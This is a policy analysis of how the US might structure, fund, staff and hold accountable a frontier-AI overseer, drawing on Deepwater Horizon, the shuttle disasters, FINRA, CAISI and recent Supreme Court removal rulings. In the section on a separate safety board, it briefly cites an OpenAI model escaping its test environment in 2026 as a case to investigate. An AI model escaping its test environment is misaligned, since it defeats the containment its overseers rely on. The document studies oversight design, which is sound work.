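On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and led to a spill of more than four million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean were the immediate causes. But it also blamed the government, writing that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" since its creation (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). The commission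 called for a structure that would give safety regulators political autonomy and technical expertise.

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar had acted before these findings came out. About a month after the explosion, he announced that he would divide the agency's "three distinct and conflicting missions", according to *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a Harvard dissertation on regulators with several purposes. By October 2010, a separate office had taken over revenue collection. A year later, leasing and safety enforcement each got its own bureau. All three remained inside the Interior Department, under the same secretary.

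Carrigan doubted that splitting the agency was the right remedy. MMS already kept its revenue staff mainly in Colorado and its offshore regulators mainly in Louisiana (The Regulatory Review, *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, 2011). Earlier reformers had wanted to consolidate the work, partly because they thought the department collected revenue badly, according to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*. His argument is a good reply to people who blame the revenue mission, but it is less convincing against those who blame leasing, because the offshore division both leased tracts and regulated the drilling on them.

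Tight funding and political pressure may explain the failures at MMS as much as its structure does. The agency's budget stayed flat during two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to a summary of the commission's findings by ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. *Why Agencies Fail*, a post on a Middlebury College blog, argues that MMS sped up permits because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to.

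The record after the break-up partly supports the doubters. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that restructuring at the new safety bureau had not fixed old weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The bureau tightened its well-control rules that year, then loosened them in 2019 under a president who wanted more drilling.

### NASA and the space shuttle

NASA had a different conflict of interest, because it both flew the shuttle and judged whether the shuttle was safe. That makes it the closest precedent for a government project that builds its own AI.

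In a teleconference with NASA on the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger in very cold weather. Their managers withdrew the advice after NASA officials challenged it. Challenger broke apart the next day, killing its crew of seven. In a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference.

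The commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency, independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created a new office whose head reported to the agency's administrator. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), published after the loss of a second shuttle, showed that the head of the new office had no direct authority over safety work in the programmes, and that safety staff at NASA's centres still depended on those programmes for money. Federal auditors had pointed this out in 1990, but NASA had not changed it. One manager in Houston held four roles across the space centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and before each launch he had to give headquarters an independent assessment of his own activities.

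Columbia's last flight showed the effects. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the shuttle 81.9 seconds after launch, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, which might have proved that the crew was in danger, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove the danger without them. They relied on a computer model, but the foam was 400 times larger than the debris it was built for. Safety staff at the main meetings were largely silent. Columbia broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died.

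The board recommended a technical authority that would set the shuttle's engineering requirements and have sole power to waive them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to Warwick.

NASA strengthened its independent engineering checks, and the shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew. This is weak evidence that the stronger checks worked. The shuttle had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 more safely without any improvement.

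### What do these cases prove?

People study these agencies because something went badly wrong, so the four cases cannot show how often a dual mandate causes harm. Regulators with a single mission also fail. Fifteen days before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. The Mine Safety and Health Administration had no duty to promote mining, but an independent panel later concluded that better enforcement might have prevented the explosion.

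Some bodies with dual mandates police their industries reasonably well. Federal law still requires the Transportation Department to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private space launches, but the FAA office with that job grounded SpaceX's Starship for months in 2023.

Carrigan's dissertation addresses the selection problem by comparing many federal agencies, including ones that had no disaster. It uses scores that the White House budget office gave to government programmes in the 2000s. On average, regulators that also had major non-regulatory duties were less successful at meeting their goals. The scores are a rough measure because agencies helped choose the goals. Agencies with several missions may also have scored lower because their work is harder.

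The same study found that combining missions can still be better than dividing them between agencies when the work needs close coordination. Carrigan and Poole (2015) explain that several missions can leave staff unsure which one comes first, but a combined agency can share information and avoid duplicating work. Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, adds that combined mandates usually do most harm when they conflict with a programme's own targets.

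The release of frontier models fits that description. At MMS, a revenue collector in Colorado and a rig inspector in Louisiana seldom had to make the same decision. An AI agency with a dual mandate would face the conflict whenever a developer wanted to release a model, because a month's delay for testing might improve safety but shrink the American lead. So although Carrigan's findings cast doubt on the MMS break-up, they give some support to separating promotion from policing for AI.

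### Does a builder make a better overseer?

One argument for having the same body promote and police AI is that people who build a technology often know best how it fails. The Columbia board's evidence supports this argument. In 1996 NASA handed much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor, and many experienced engineers moved to other jobs. The board concluded that NASA's own technical knowledge had eroded and that its safety system had weakened as a result. An AI overseer that only read companies' reports could also lose technical knowledge and become worse at overseeing safety.

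The US Navy's reactor programme, with its long record of avoiding meltdowns, is the best example of a builder that polices itself. The same organisation oversees research, design, construction, training and maintenance, which keeps its experts close to the work. The Navy also started SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent submarines from flooding, two months after losing the USS Thresher in 1963. SUBSAFE programme managers, who are responsible for deadlines, can't relax a requirement without approval from both a technical authority and a separate organisation that checks compliance.

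An overseer can also acquire expertise without building anything. The Aerospace Corporation is a nonprofit research centre that works for the government, the same legal form that the Federation of American Scientists proposed for a national AI laboratory. When the Columbia board studied it, its technical staff of about 2,200 followed each Air Force rocket from design requirements to flight and certified in writing that it was ready to launch. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for rockets that went through this process, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. Differences between the rockets may explain part of that gap, but the example still weakens the claim that only a builder can understand a technology well enough to police it.

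For AI, the equivalent would be examiners who run their own experiments on unreleased models and have no stake in the release date. The government evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies could do this if their careers did not depend on how quickly American models reached the market.

### Where each design puts promotion and policing

| Design | Who promotes AI | Who polices it | Who settles a conflict |
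|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regulator, such as Sunstein's commission | Other departments | The regulator | The regulator, within limits set by Congress and the courts |
| Regulator inside Commerce, as in the three bills | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | Usually the commerce secretary |
| Super Intelligence Force | The task force and existing departments | Existing agencies, which the task force coordinates | The president |
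| Security agency, such as the NSA | The agency, as a user that wants new models quickly | The agency, through voluntary tests | The agency's director or the president |
| Agency modelled on NASA | The agency, if it builds or pays for AI | The agency for its own projects; nobody for private models | The agency's administrator |
| Industry-funded standards body | The companies that pay for it | The body, under a government supervisor | The body's board, then the supervisor |

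The bills in Congress would recreate part of the AEC problem inside the Commerce Department. Since October 2025 the department has run a programme to help American companies sell AI abroad. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the secretary in charge of that programme would also decide whether to suspend a model. If the model were part of a large export deal, the secretary would have a strong reason to look for a milder remedy.

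A dual mandate is easier to defend for the Super Intelligence Force. Somebody has to weigh safety against the lead over China, and the president can reasonably want advisers who consider both. The task force also cannot license or block models, so its conflicting aims affect what it recommends more than what any company may do. But its members might settle the argument among themselves and give the president only a compromise. An independent technical judgement, delivered in writing before they negotiate, would reduce that risk.

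A research agency like NASA could avoid most of the conflict by studying other developers' models and building none of its own. A national project to build advanced AI would still face it, because the project's managers would have both a deadline and the power to declare their own system safe. Managers of the space shuttle programme were in the same position, but an AI project would also be in a race with China.

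An industry-funded body can also have a dual mandate. FINRA's predecessor owned the Nasdaq stock market while policing the dealers who traded on it. After scandals in the 1990s, it moved its regulators into a separate subsidiary, and over the following decade it sold Nasdaq.

### An internal wall or a separate safety board?

A wall inside Commerce could work, but it would have to be much stronger than the AEC's or NASA's. The Columbia board's recommendations apply here fairly directly. Congress would give the AI regulator its own budget line, so that the department's trade officials could not restrict its funding. The regulator alone would set safety requirements and grant exceptions. Under the FRONTIER text's emergency power, the secretary makes the decision and only has to consult the under secretary, which is close to the opposite. Congress could instead let the under secretary suspend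 a model, and require the secretary to publish reasons for lifting a suspension.

The burden of proof matters too. Columbia's engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, and the board said high-risk organisations should demand proof of safety instead. The MONITOR Act comes closer to this, because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under FRONTIER, the government would have to show a danger. This reasonably protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it works badly if the regulator cannot get the evidence.

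A separate safety board would solve a different part of the problem by investigating accidents independently. Congress put the National Transportation Safety Board inside the Transportation Department in 1967, then made it fully independent from 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. The board investigates accidents and publishes recommendations, and the transportation secretary must answer those addressed to the department within 90 days. A similar AI board could reconstruct how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in the summer of 2026, and say whether officials had ignored earlier warnings because they wanted the company to succeed.

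Such a board would make it harder to hide a conflict of interest, and it could monitor any of the designs, including the existing agencies. But it would do most of its work after an accident, and it could not order anyone to act on its advice. The NTSB, for example, had recommended fire protection for cargo holds eight years before the ValuJet crash. A regulator outside Commerce would be more dependable for decisions to block a model, with a strong internal wall as the second choice. A board could check whether either one was working.

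## Money and staff

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, receives about $10 million a year from Congress, while NASA receives about $24 billion. A new AI overseer's budget would probably fall between the two, and would largely determine how many models it could examine and how thoroughly.

### What comparable bodies spend

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, puts the centre's total at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. On that count, a third of the centre's money was temporary.

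The administration wants to spend more on the centre. In January Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. The 2027 budget request would raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). Even OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money, ABC News reports.

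Representative Jay Obernolte's House bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the administration requested. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to approve the money each year. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the lower figure to a House rule that keeps such bills under a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

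Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million (about $88 million) a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October the British government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Transformer says the institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the institute's workforce at roughly 100, which would mean CAISSI has about 30 people.

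For an industry-funded body, the best comparison is FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) shows operating revenue of $1.66 billion.

| Body and year | Annual money | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, 2026 | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | About 30, by inference | Roll Call; IFP; Transformer |
| CAISSI under the House bill, 2027–2032 | $20 million authorised | Cap on technical experts | Roll Call |
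| UK AI Security Institute, current | £66 million (about $88 million) | More than 100 technical staff | AI Security Institute |
| National Security Council, 2024 | Under $20 million | Policy staff capped at 200 | Federal budget and statute |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2025 | $944 million, about 85% recovered in fees | About 2,800 | The commission's budget |
| FINRA, 2025 | $1.66 billion | About 4,000 | FINRA for revenue |
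| NASA, 2026 | $24.4 billion, about 0.3% of federal spending | About 14,000 civil servants | Federal budget and NASA |
| NASA, 1966 | $5.9 billion, or 4.4% of federal spending (about $60 billion in today's money) | About 36,000 civil servants | NASA's historical records |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spends about $10 million for each of the country's 94 operating reactors, although some of that pays for other work, such as reviewing new designs. Congress gives CAISI about $10 million to examine the whole AI industry.

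### Yearly appropriations

CAISSI and NASA depend on money that Congress approves each year. An agency drafts its request more than a year before the fiscal year begins. Its department and the White House budget office revise the request, and then committees in the House and Senate write their own figures. In June 2026 NIST, CAISSI's parent, was already working on its request for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027.

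IFP points out that the administration prepared its 2027 budget request for the centre before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better at hacking than earlier models. Officials who realised in the spring that they needed more testers had to find the money elsewhere or wait.

Budgets can also change sharply from year to year. NIST received $1,157 million in 2025 and $1,847 million in 2026. For 2027 the administration asked for $854 million, while House appropriators proposed $1,300 million. Local projects requested by members of Congress account for much of the change. But NIST's laboratories would lose more than $100 million under either plan, so CAISSI would have to expand while its parent agency, NIST, was being cut.

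Congress can close an office without repealing the law that created it, by ending its funding. In 1995 a new Republican majority did this to the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised lawmakers on science since the 1970s and cost about $22 million a year by the end. The law is still in place, but the office has had no staff for three decades. The head of an AI testing office would therefore have reason to hesitate before publishing findings that embarrassed a company with allies on the appropriations committees.

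### Fees from regulated companies

A regulator can instead charge the companies it oversees. The NRC charges utilities a little over $5 million a year for each operating reactor and bills applicants by the hour for reviewing their designs. Congress still sets the commission's total budget and can cut it, but cutting a regulator that recovers most of its costs saves taxpayers very little.

Hourly billing is hard on small companies, which pay for every extra question before they have earned anything. Congress responded in 2024 by ordering a discount for developers of new kinds of reactor. The rate for their applications fell from $318 an hour to $148 in October 2025. If an AI regulator charged for each review, a company could save money by calling a major new model a minor update, a problem that a flat annual fee would avoid.

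Fees are steady as long as there are enough companies to pay them. When a reactor closes, the owners of the others have to cover more of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's general costs, and Congress has limited how far their annual fees can rise. The problem would be worse in AI. If five developers shared the cost equally and one stopped building frontier models, the other four would each pay 25% more.

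Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for reviews since 1992. In return, the FDA agreed to deadlines for its decisions. It negotiates the terms with the industry every five years before Congress renews them. The fees paid for more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the paper's data. If AI companies also paid fees for their oversight, Congress could reduce this risk by setting the fees itself and not tying them to negotiated deadlines.

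### Industry dues

FINRA receives no taxpayer money. About two-thirds of its revenue comes from fees based on firms' income, trading and number of registered staff, according to its *2026 Annual Budget Summary*. Most of the rest comes from charges for services such as qualifying exams. FINRA has to file any change in fees, like its other rules, with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

This income rises and falls with the market. FINRA's operating revenue fell from $1.15 billion in 2021 to $1.10 billion in 2022, while its operating expenses rose by nearly $100 million. Trading later boomed, and FINRA returned $150 million to its members. It can get through a bad year by drawing on its reserves, which came originally from the sale of Nasdaq and which it aims to keep equal to at least a year's spending. A new AI body would start without such reserves.

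FINRA also accounts for fines separately from its ordinary budget, and does not consider them when setting staff pay. This is worth copying, because examiners should not need to find violations to keep their jobs. It also makes it harder for a company to dismiss a fine as fundraising.

Dues based on revenue would suit AI fairly well, since the money would grow with the industry. But if five AI companies funded a voluntary body equally, any one of them could quit and cut the budget by a fifth. Mark Thomas's plan to collect the money from providers of computing power is better on this point, because a developer would keep paying indirectly even if it disliked the body's findings.

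### Borrowed staff

White House offices usually grow by borrowing staff from other agencies, which often keep paying their salaries. The Office of Science and Technology Policy gets its own money through a single account in a yearly spending law, with an authorised number of staff (House Science Committee, 2026). That account is only about $8 million, but borrowed officials let the office take on more work than this would pay for. Most of the National Security Council's staff are also on loan.

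Borrowing experts is quick, but it leaves the lending agency with fewer of them. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with Commerce. If the centre has about 30 people, it would lose about a tenth of its staff, although the three might do more good closer to the decisions.

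Borrowed officials may also hesitate to criticise an agency they will soon return to. Borrowing from outside government can create worse conflicts of interest. A 1970 law lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits and share the cost of their salaries. In 2022 Politico reported that a charity backed by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had indirectly paid two officials in the White House science office. An AI overseer that used this law would need to check who funds any nonprofit that lends it staff.

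### Illustration: what would it cost to test every major release?

The calculation below is an illustration. It assumes:

- 30 major releases a year, made up of five from each of five American developers and five from abroad.
- Ten testers working for six weeks on each model. At 45 working weeks a year, this takes 40 people.
- Another 40 technical staff who build new tests and keep old ones up to date.
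- One support worker for every eight technical staff, which is within the range IFP uses.
- A cost of $350,000 per person. IFP arrives at this figure by taking a salary of $195,200 and adding benefits and overheads.
- $300,000 of computing for each model. This is more generous than IFP's estimate, because models can now work on a task for days.
- Outside specialists, such as biologists, at 10% of the cost of staff.

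| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 90 people × $350,000 | $31.5 million |
| Computing | 30 models × $300,000 | $9.0 million |
| Outside specialists | 10% of $31.5 million | $3.2 million |
| **Total** | | **About $44 million** |

IFP estimates that a centre would cost $26 million if it did only the basics and $84 million if it did everything in the 2025 AI Action Plan, including international standards and tracking foreign AI. So $44 million is plausible for testing alone.

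Doubling the number of releases would raise the cost to only about $70 million, because the same people could still build the tests. Paying the technical staff $500,000 each, with overheads rising in proportion, would raise the cost to about $92 million even with 30 releases. The estimate depends more on salaries than on the number of releases.

| Design | Could it pay $44 million a year? |
|---|---|
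| Regulator in Commerce with yearly appropriations | Not at present. CAISSI's $10 million would cover less than a quarter, the House bill's $20 million less than half and the administration's $28 million less than two-thirds |
| Regulator funded by fees | Yes. Five developers would pay about $8.7 million each, less than 0.2% of revenue for a company with sales of $5 billion |
| White House czar | No. The science office and the National Security Council together have less than $30 million for all their work |
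| Security agency | Yes. The national intelligence budget is more than $70 billion, though testing would compete with other secret programmes |
| Agency modelled on NASA | Yes, even with a small fraction of NASA's funding. The cost is less than 0.2% of NASA's budget |
| Industry-funded standards body | Yes, if the companies stay in. The cost is about 3% of FINRA's revenue |

The country can easily afford to test advanced AI. By IFP's figures, an F-35 fighter costs nearly twice as much as a year of testing. A White House czar is the only design that clearly could not pay for the testing, but a czar could ask another agency to do it.

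If a developer refused access to an unreleased model, though, the government could have 80 technical staff and still nothing to test.

### Why hiring is hard

An agency with enough money might still struggle to fill those 80 technical posts. The America First Policy Institute reports that the main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025. Bonuses could raise that to at most $250,600. The median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000, and star researchers can earn far more.

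Hiring is also slow. Until 2028, agencies can use a power called direct hire to skip much of the normal process for technical AI jobs, but they cannot skip security clearances. A top-secret clearance took about eight months on average in late 2024. NIST also says CAISI's staff must be American citizens and generally work in person, in Washington or San Francisco. The citizenship rule excludes many foreign researchers at American AI companies.

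Federal ethics rules generally bar officials from decisions that affect companies they own shares in, so an engineer from OpenAI might have to sell their shares before testing its models. Officials can defer the tax on such a sale if they put the money into government bonds or diversified funds, but they still miss out on any later gains in the shares. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and perhaps $900 billion by May 2026.

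Part-time advisers can keep some investments with a waiver, as David Sacks did, but letting people test models from companies they own shares in would be much harder to defend.

### What Britain does differently

The British institute's experience suggests that pay is only part of the problem. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), almost exactly the limit on the main American scale. *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute, lists a base salary of about £75,000 at the top level, plus a special technical allowance of £70,000. Pay is generally lower in London than in San Francisco, so the offer probably looks better there. But many of its employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, according to The New York Times.

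One of its team leaders, Xander Davies, is an American who went to the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. The institute offers staff access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and the chance to publish. It encourages people of any nationality to apply, although new staff must pass security checks.

CAISSI has been a riskier place to work. In April the White House removed CAISSI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer. A researcher who might take a large pay cut to do important public work would be less likely to do so if the job could end within a week. Letting CAISSI publish again and giving it a permanent director would cost almost nothing.

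### Ways around the limits

The America First Policy Institute wants to expand the US Tech Force, which brings technical staff into agencies for one or two years. The programme is recruiting cohorts of 1,000 and received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, so plenty of people seem willing to try government work. Short terms keep an agency's knowledge up to date. But testers who expect to return to an AI company the following year might not want to offend it, so perhaps they should agree to wait a year or two before working for any company they have tested.

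The institute also suggests a reserve of part-time experts who could keep their private jobs. Such a reserve would be useful for buying software or fixing government systems, but it is a poor way to staff an AI overseer, because the best candidates would often work for the companies it oversees.

A better proposal would let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay scale, copying the Pentagon's authority to hire "highly qualified experts". Twenty experts might be enough to lead the teams in the illustration, but not to fill them. Obernolte's bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" at CAISSI. He offered an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew it.

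Congress could give an AI regulator its own pay scale, as it did for bank regulators in 1989 and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2002. The regulator still could not match pay at the AI companies, but it could pay well above the ordinary federal limit.

Some of the designs avoid the limits on government pay. FINRA is a private body and tries to pay competitive salaries. The national laboratory proposed by the Federation of American Scientists could do the same, but Commerce would still need some officials who understood AI well enough to notice when the laboratory was wrong.

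## Accountability: who can dismiss, question and overrule the overseer

An AI overseer with enough money and good examiners could still bury an awkward finding, or treat a company harshly because the president dislikes it. Five questions help to show whether anyone outside could discover this and correct it:

- Who appoints the head, and who can dismiss him or her?
- Can Congress make the head testify?
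- Can the public see the records?
- Can a company or a citizen challenge a decision in court?
- Can an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examine the files?

Until June 2026, the main advantage of an independent commission was that Congress could stop the president from firing its members without good reason. The Supreme Court has now removed most of that advantage.

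### The ruling on dismissals

In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). By law he could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He accused them of none of these, and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that upheld the same law.

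In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled that precedent on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. In his view, officials who use some of that power are the president's assistants, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will.

Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a law "against private parties", though he did not say exactly where that power ends. He gave three examples from the FTC's work: making binding rules, deciding cases against companies itself, and suing them in federal court. Cass Sunstein's proposed AI commission would make rules and impose penalties, so the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will.

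The Federal Reserve is an exception. Trump had tried to fire one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep Cook in office while her lawsuit continued. The majority found that the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and shielded from presidential control.

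Supporters of an AI commission could argue that it needs the same protection from dismissal as the Federal Reserve. A president facing an election may want lower interest rates now even if they cause inflation later, and may likewise want a popular AI model on sale before its dangers are clear. But the Fed's exception rests mainly on historical precedents such as the First Bank of the United States, and AI has no equivalent.

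Congress could still write protection from dismissal into an AI law, but the president might end up controlling powers meant for an independent body. When the Court finds such a clause unconstitutional, it usually strikes out only that clause and leaves the rest of the law in force. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, asked whether Congress would have given the existing agencies so much power if it had foreseen that the president would control them. Lawmakers writing an AI bill now should assume that the president will control any powers they create.

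### What Congress can still do

The ruling leaves more room for a body that only investigates. The Court said Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, which can include gathering information. An office that tested models and reported to Congress might therefore stay independent of the president, as long as it could not punish or block anyone. Congress could give the Commerce Department the power to block models.

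That would protect the findings from the White House, but not from Congress. The majority in *Slaughter* quoted a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, then a law professor, observed that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's own authority over it. Kagan, now a justice, dissented in the case, but her point is a reasonable warning about an office whose budget and reports would go through the same congressional committees.

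The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests procedural rules instead of removal protections for a commission that regulates companies. Congress could forbid the commission to act unless a minimum number of members take part, or require more than a bare majority for a decision.

Suppose a law gave an AI commission five members, no more than three of them from one party, and required four votes for any decision. The president's party would need at least one vote from the other party. The president could fire both of the other party's members, as Trump did at the FTC, but the remaining three couldn't decide anything until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

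How much the loss of a quorum would deter a president from firing commissioners depends on whether AI companies need a licence for new models. If they do, a commission without enough members could not approve any, and the companies would press the president to fill the seats. If they don't, a president who opposes regulation could stop the commission's work by firing two people. Something similar happened at the National Labor Relations Board, which lacked enough members to decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed one member.

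A four-vote rule would also be dangerous in an emergency, because two absent members could stop the commission from acting. The chair would need the power to suspend a model for a few days while the others gathered.

### Would a president's promise be enough?

As a fallback, Sunstein suggests that the president publicly promise to dismiss commissioners only for good cause. He thinks this could be important even though nobody could enforce it.

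Unwritten limits on the president's power to dismiss officials sometimes last. The 1934 law that created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not say that the president needed a reason to dismiss its members, but for decades presidents and judges generally assumed that one was required.

In 1973 Elliot Richardson, President Nixon's choice for attorney general, promised the Senate that he would not fire the Watergate special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, except for extraordinary improprieties, and he put the promise into a regulation. When Nixon ordered him to fire Cox that October, Richardson resigned, and so did his deputy. The third in line, Robert Bork, fired Cox. The public reaction was so fierce that Bork appointed a new prosecutor, with stronger guarantees of independence, less than two weeks later. A federal judge also ruled that the dismissal had been illegal because the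 regulation was still in force.

Richardson's promise did not save Cox, but it made firing him very damaging for Nixon, partly because Richardson had made it personally to the senators who confirmed him. The regulation also helped, because it gave a judge a rule to apply. A president who liked Sunstein's idea could copy this with a written order requiring a published reason and a waiting period before any dismissal. A court might not enforce the order against the president after *Slaughter*, and the next president could cancel it.

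Even a statute of this kind can fail to protect an overseer. Federal law requires presidents to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025 without that notice. In September, a judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

Under the *Cook* decision, a Federal Reserve governor facing dismissal must receive an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond, and a court can then decide whether the cause is serious enough. An AI commissioner protected only by the president's promise would lack these safeguards and could be dismissed immediately.

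Sunstein's promise is therefore worth having, but Congress should not rely on it when deciding how much power to give a commission. The promise would also have to come from a president who wanted a regulator to have some independence. Trump seems unlikely to make it, since he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

### Elected control and expert judgement

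Presidential control is a form of accountability. Roberts argued that when officials use power badly, voters should know whom to blame and whom to fire. If an independent commission released a disastrous AI model, a president could truthfully say that a predecessor had appointed most of its members, and voters could not remove them.

An agency independent of the president can still come under the influence of the industry it regulates. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the first modern independent agency, spent decades protecting railways and lorry firms from competition. Congress cut back its powers in 1980 and abolished it in 1995.

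In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that some decisions should not depend on who is in office or whom that person favours. She pointed out that firing one party's members also defeats other safeguards, such as long terms and rules on party balance.

A case from drug regulation supports the argument for insulating experts, but not necessarily the people in charge. In 1960 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer, to review thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The manufacturer contacted her and her superiors about 50 times, but she kept asking for better evidence. By the time the company gave up, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The head of the FDA had no special protection from dismissal, but that mattered less than Kelsey's ability to refuse approval and keep her job.

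The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. Whether a model can help an amateur make a virus is a technical question, and the answer should not change after an election. But elected officials have a better claim than examiners to decide how much risk the country should accept in return for a useful model, because that is a political question. An AI law could protect the examiners and require them to publish their findings, while leaving the decision to block a model with someone the president can dismiss. The published findings would let voters see when the president had overruled the experts.

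However, protecting the examiners may become harder. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* could also affect civil servants' job protections, although the Court did not address them. Trump had already ordered agencies in January 2025 to create a new category for career officials whose jobs influence policy, making them easier to dismiss.

### Who has to answer Congress's questions?

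Congress could easily question a regulator in the Commerce Department. Its head would need Senate confirmation, and senators often make nominees promise to testify when asked. The department also asks Congress for money every year, which gives committees strong leverage over officials who refuse to appear.

White House advisers often refuse to testify before Congress. Under presidents of both parties, the Justice Department has claimed that Congress cannot force the president's closest advisers to testify at all about their official work. Federal judges rejected this claim in 2008 and 2019, but no higher court issued a final ruling in either case. In the second case, a House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019. The committee questioned him behind closed doors in June 2021, after Trump had left office.

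Whether Congress can question an overseer depends heavily on the type of post, as Tom Ridge's two jobs in homeland security show. In 2002 senators from both parties wanted him to testify about the president's request for billions of dollars for homeland security. The White House refused because he was a presidential adviser, and offered informal briefings instead. After Ridge became the Senate-confirmed secretary of homeland security the next year, he testified regularly on much the same subjects.

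Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's AI task force, is easier to question than most czars because he is also the director of national intelligence. The director testifies to the intelligence committees and must by law keep them informed. But those committees do much of their work in secret, and Clayton could still decline to reveal his advice to Trump. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) is in a similar position, whereas a NASA administrator testifies mostly in public.

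### Which records can the public see?

The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request records from a federal agency, subject to nine exemptions. It covers the Commerce Department and NASA, but not the National Security Council (NSC).

The ruling on the NSC came from a lawsuit over emails. In January 1989, as the Reagan administration was ending, the journalist Scott Armstrong and others sued to stop the White House from erasing its electronic messages. Iran-Contra investigators had already found important evidence in backups of the same email system. In 1996, in *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President*, a federal appeals court decided by two votes to one that the NSC was not an agency under the public-records law. The majority reasoned that the council works closely with the president and has no substantial authority of its own. The decision meant that the council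 no longer had to answer public requests for records, as it had done for years.

The NSC must still preserve its records under a separate law on presidential records. But the public cannot request them until at least five years after the president leaves office, and the president can keep some categories closed for twelve. If the NSC staff mishandled a dangerous model in 2027, during Trump's term, the public might have to wait until 2034 to request the records.

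The same court ruled similarly in 1993 on President Reagan's task force on regulation, made up of the vice president and several cabinet members. Clayton's task force looks much like it, so its own papers are probably closed to the public too. Reporters could ask the member agencies for their copies, though the agencies can often withhold internal advice. The study of AI risk by Trump's science advisers should be easier to follow, because a 1972 law generally requires outside advisory committees to meet in public.

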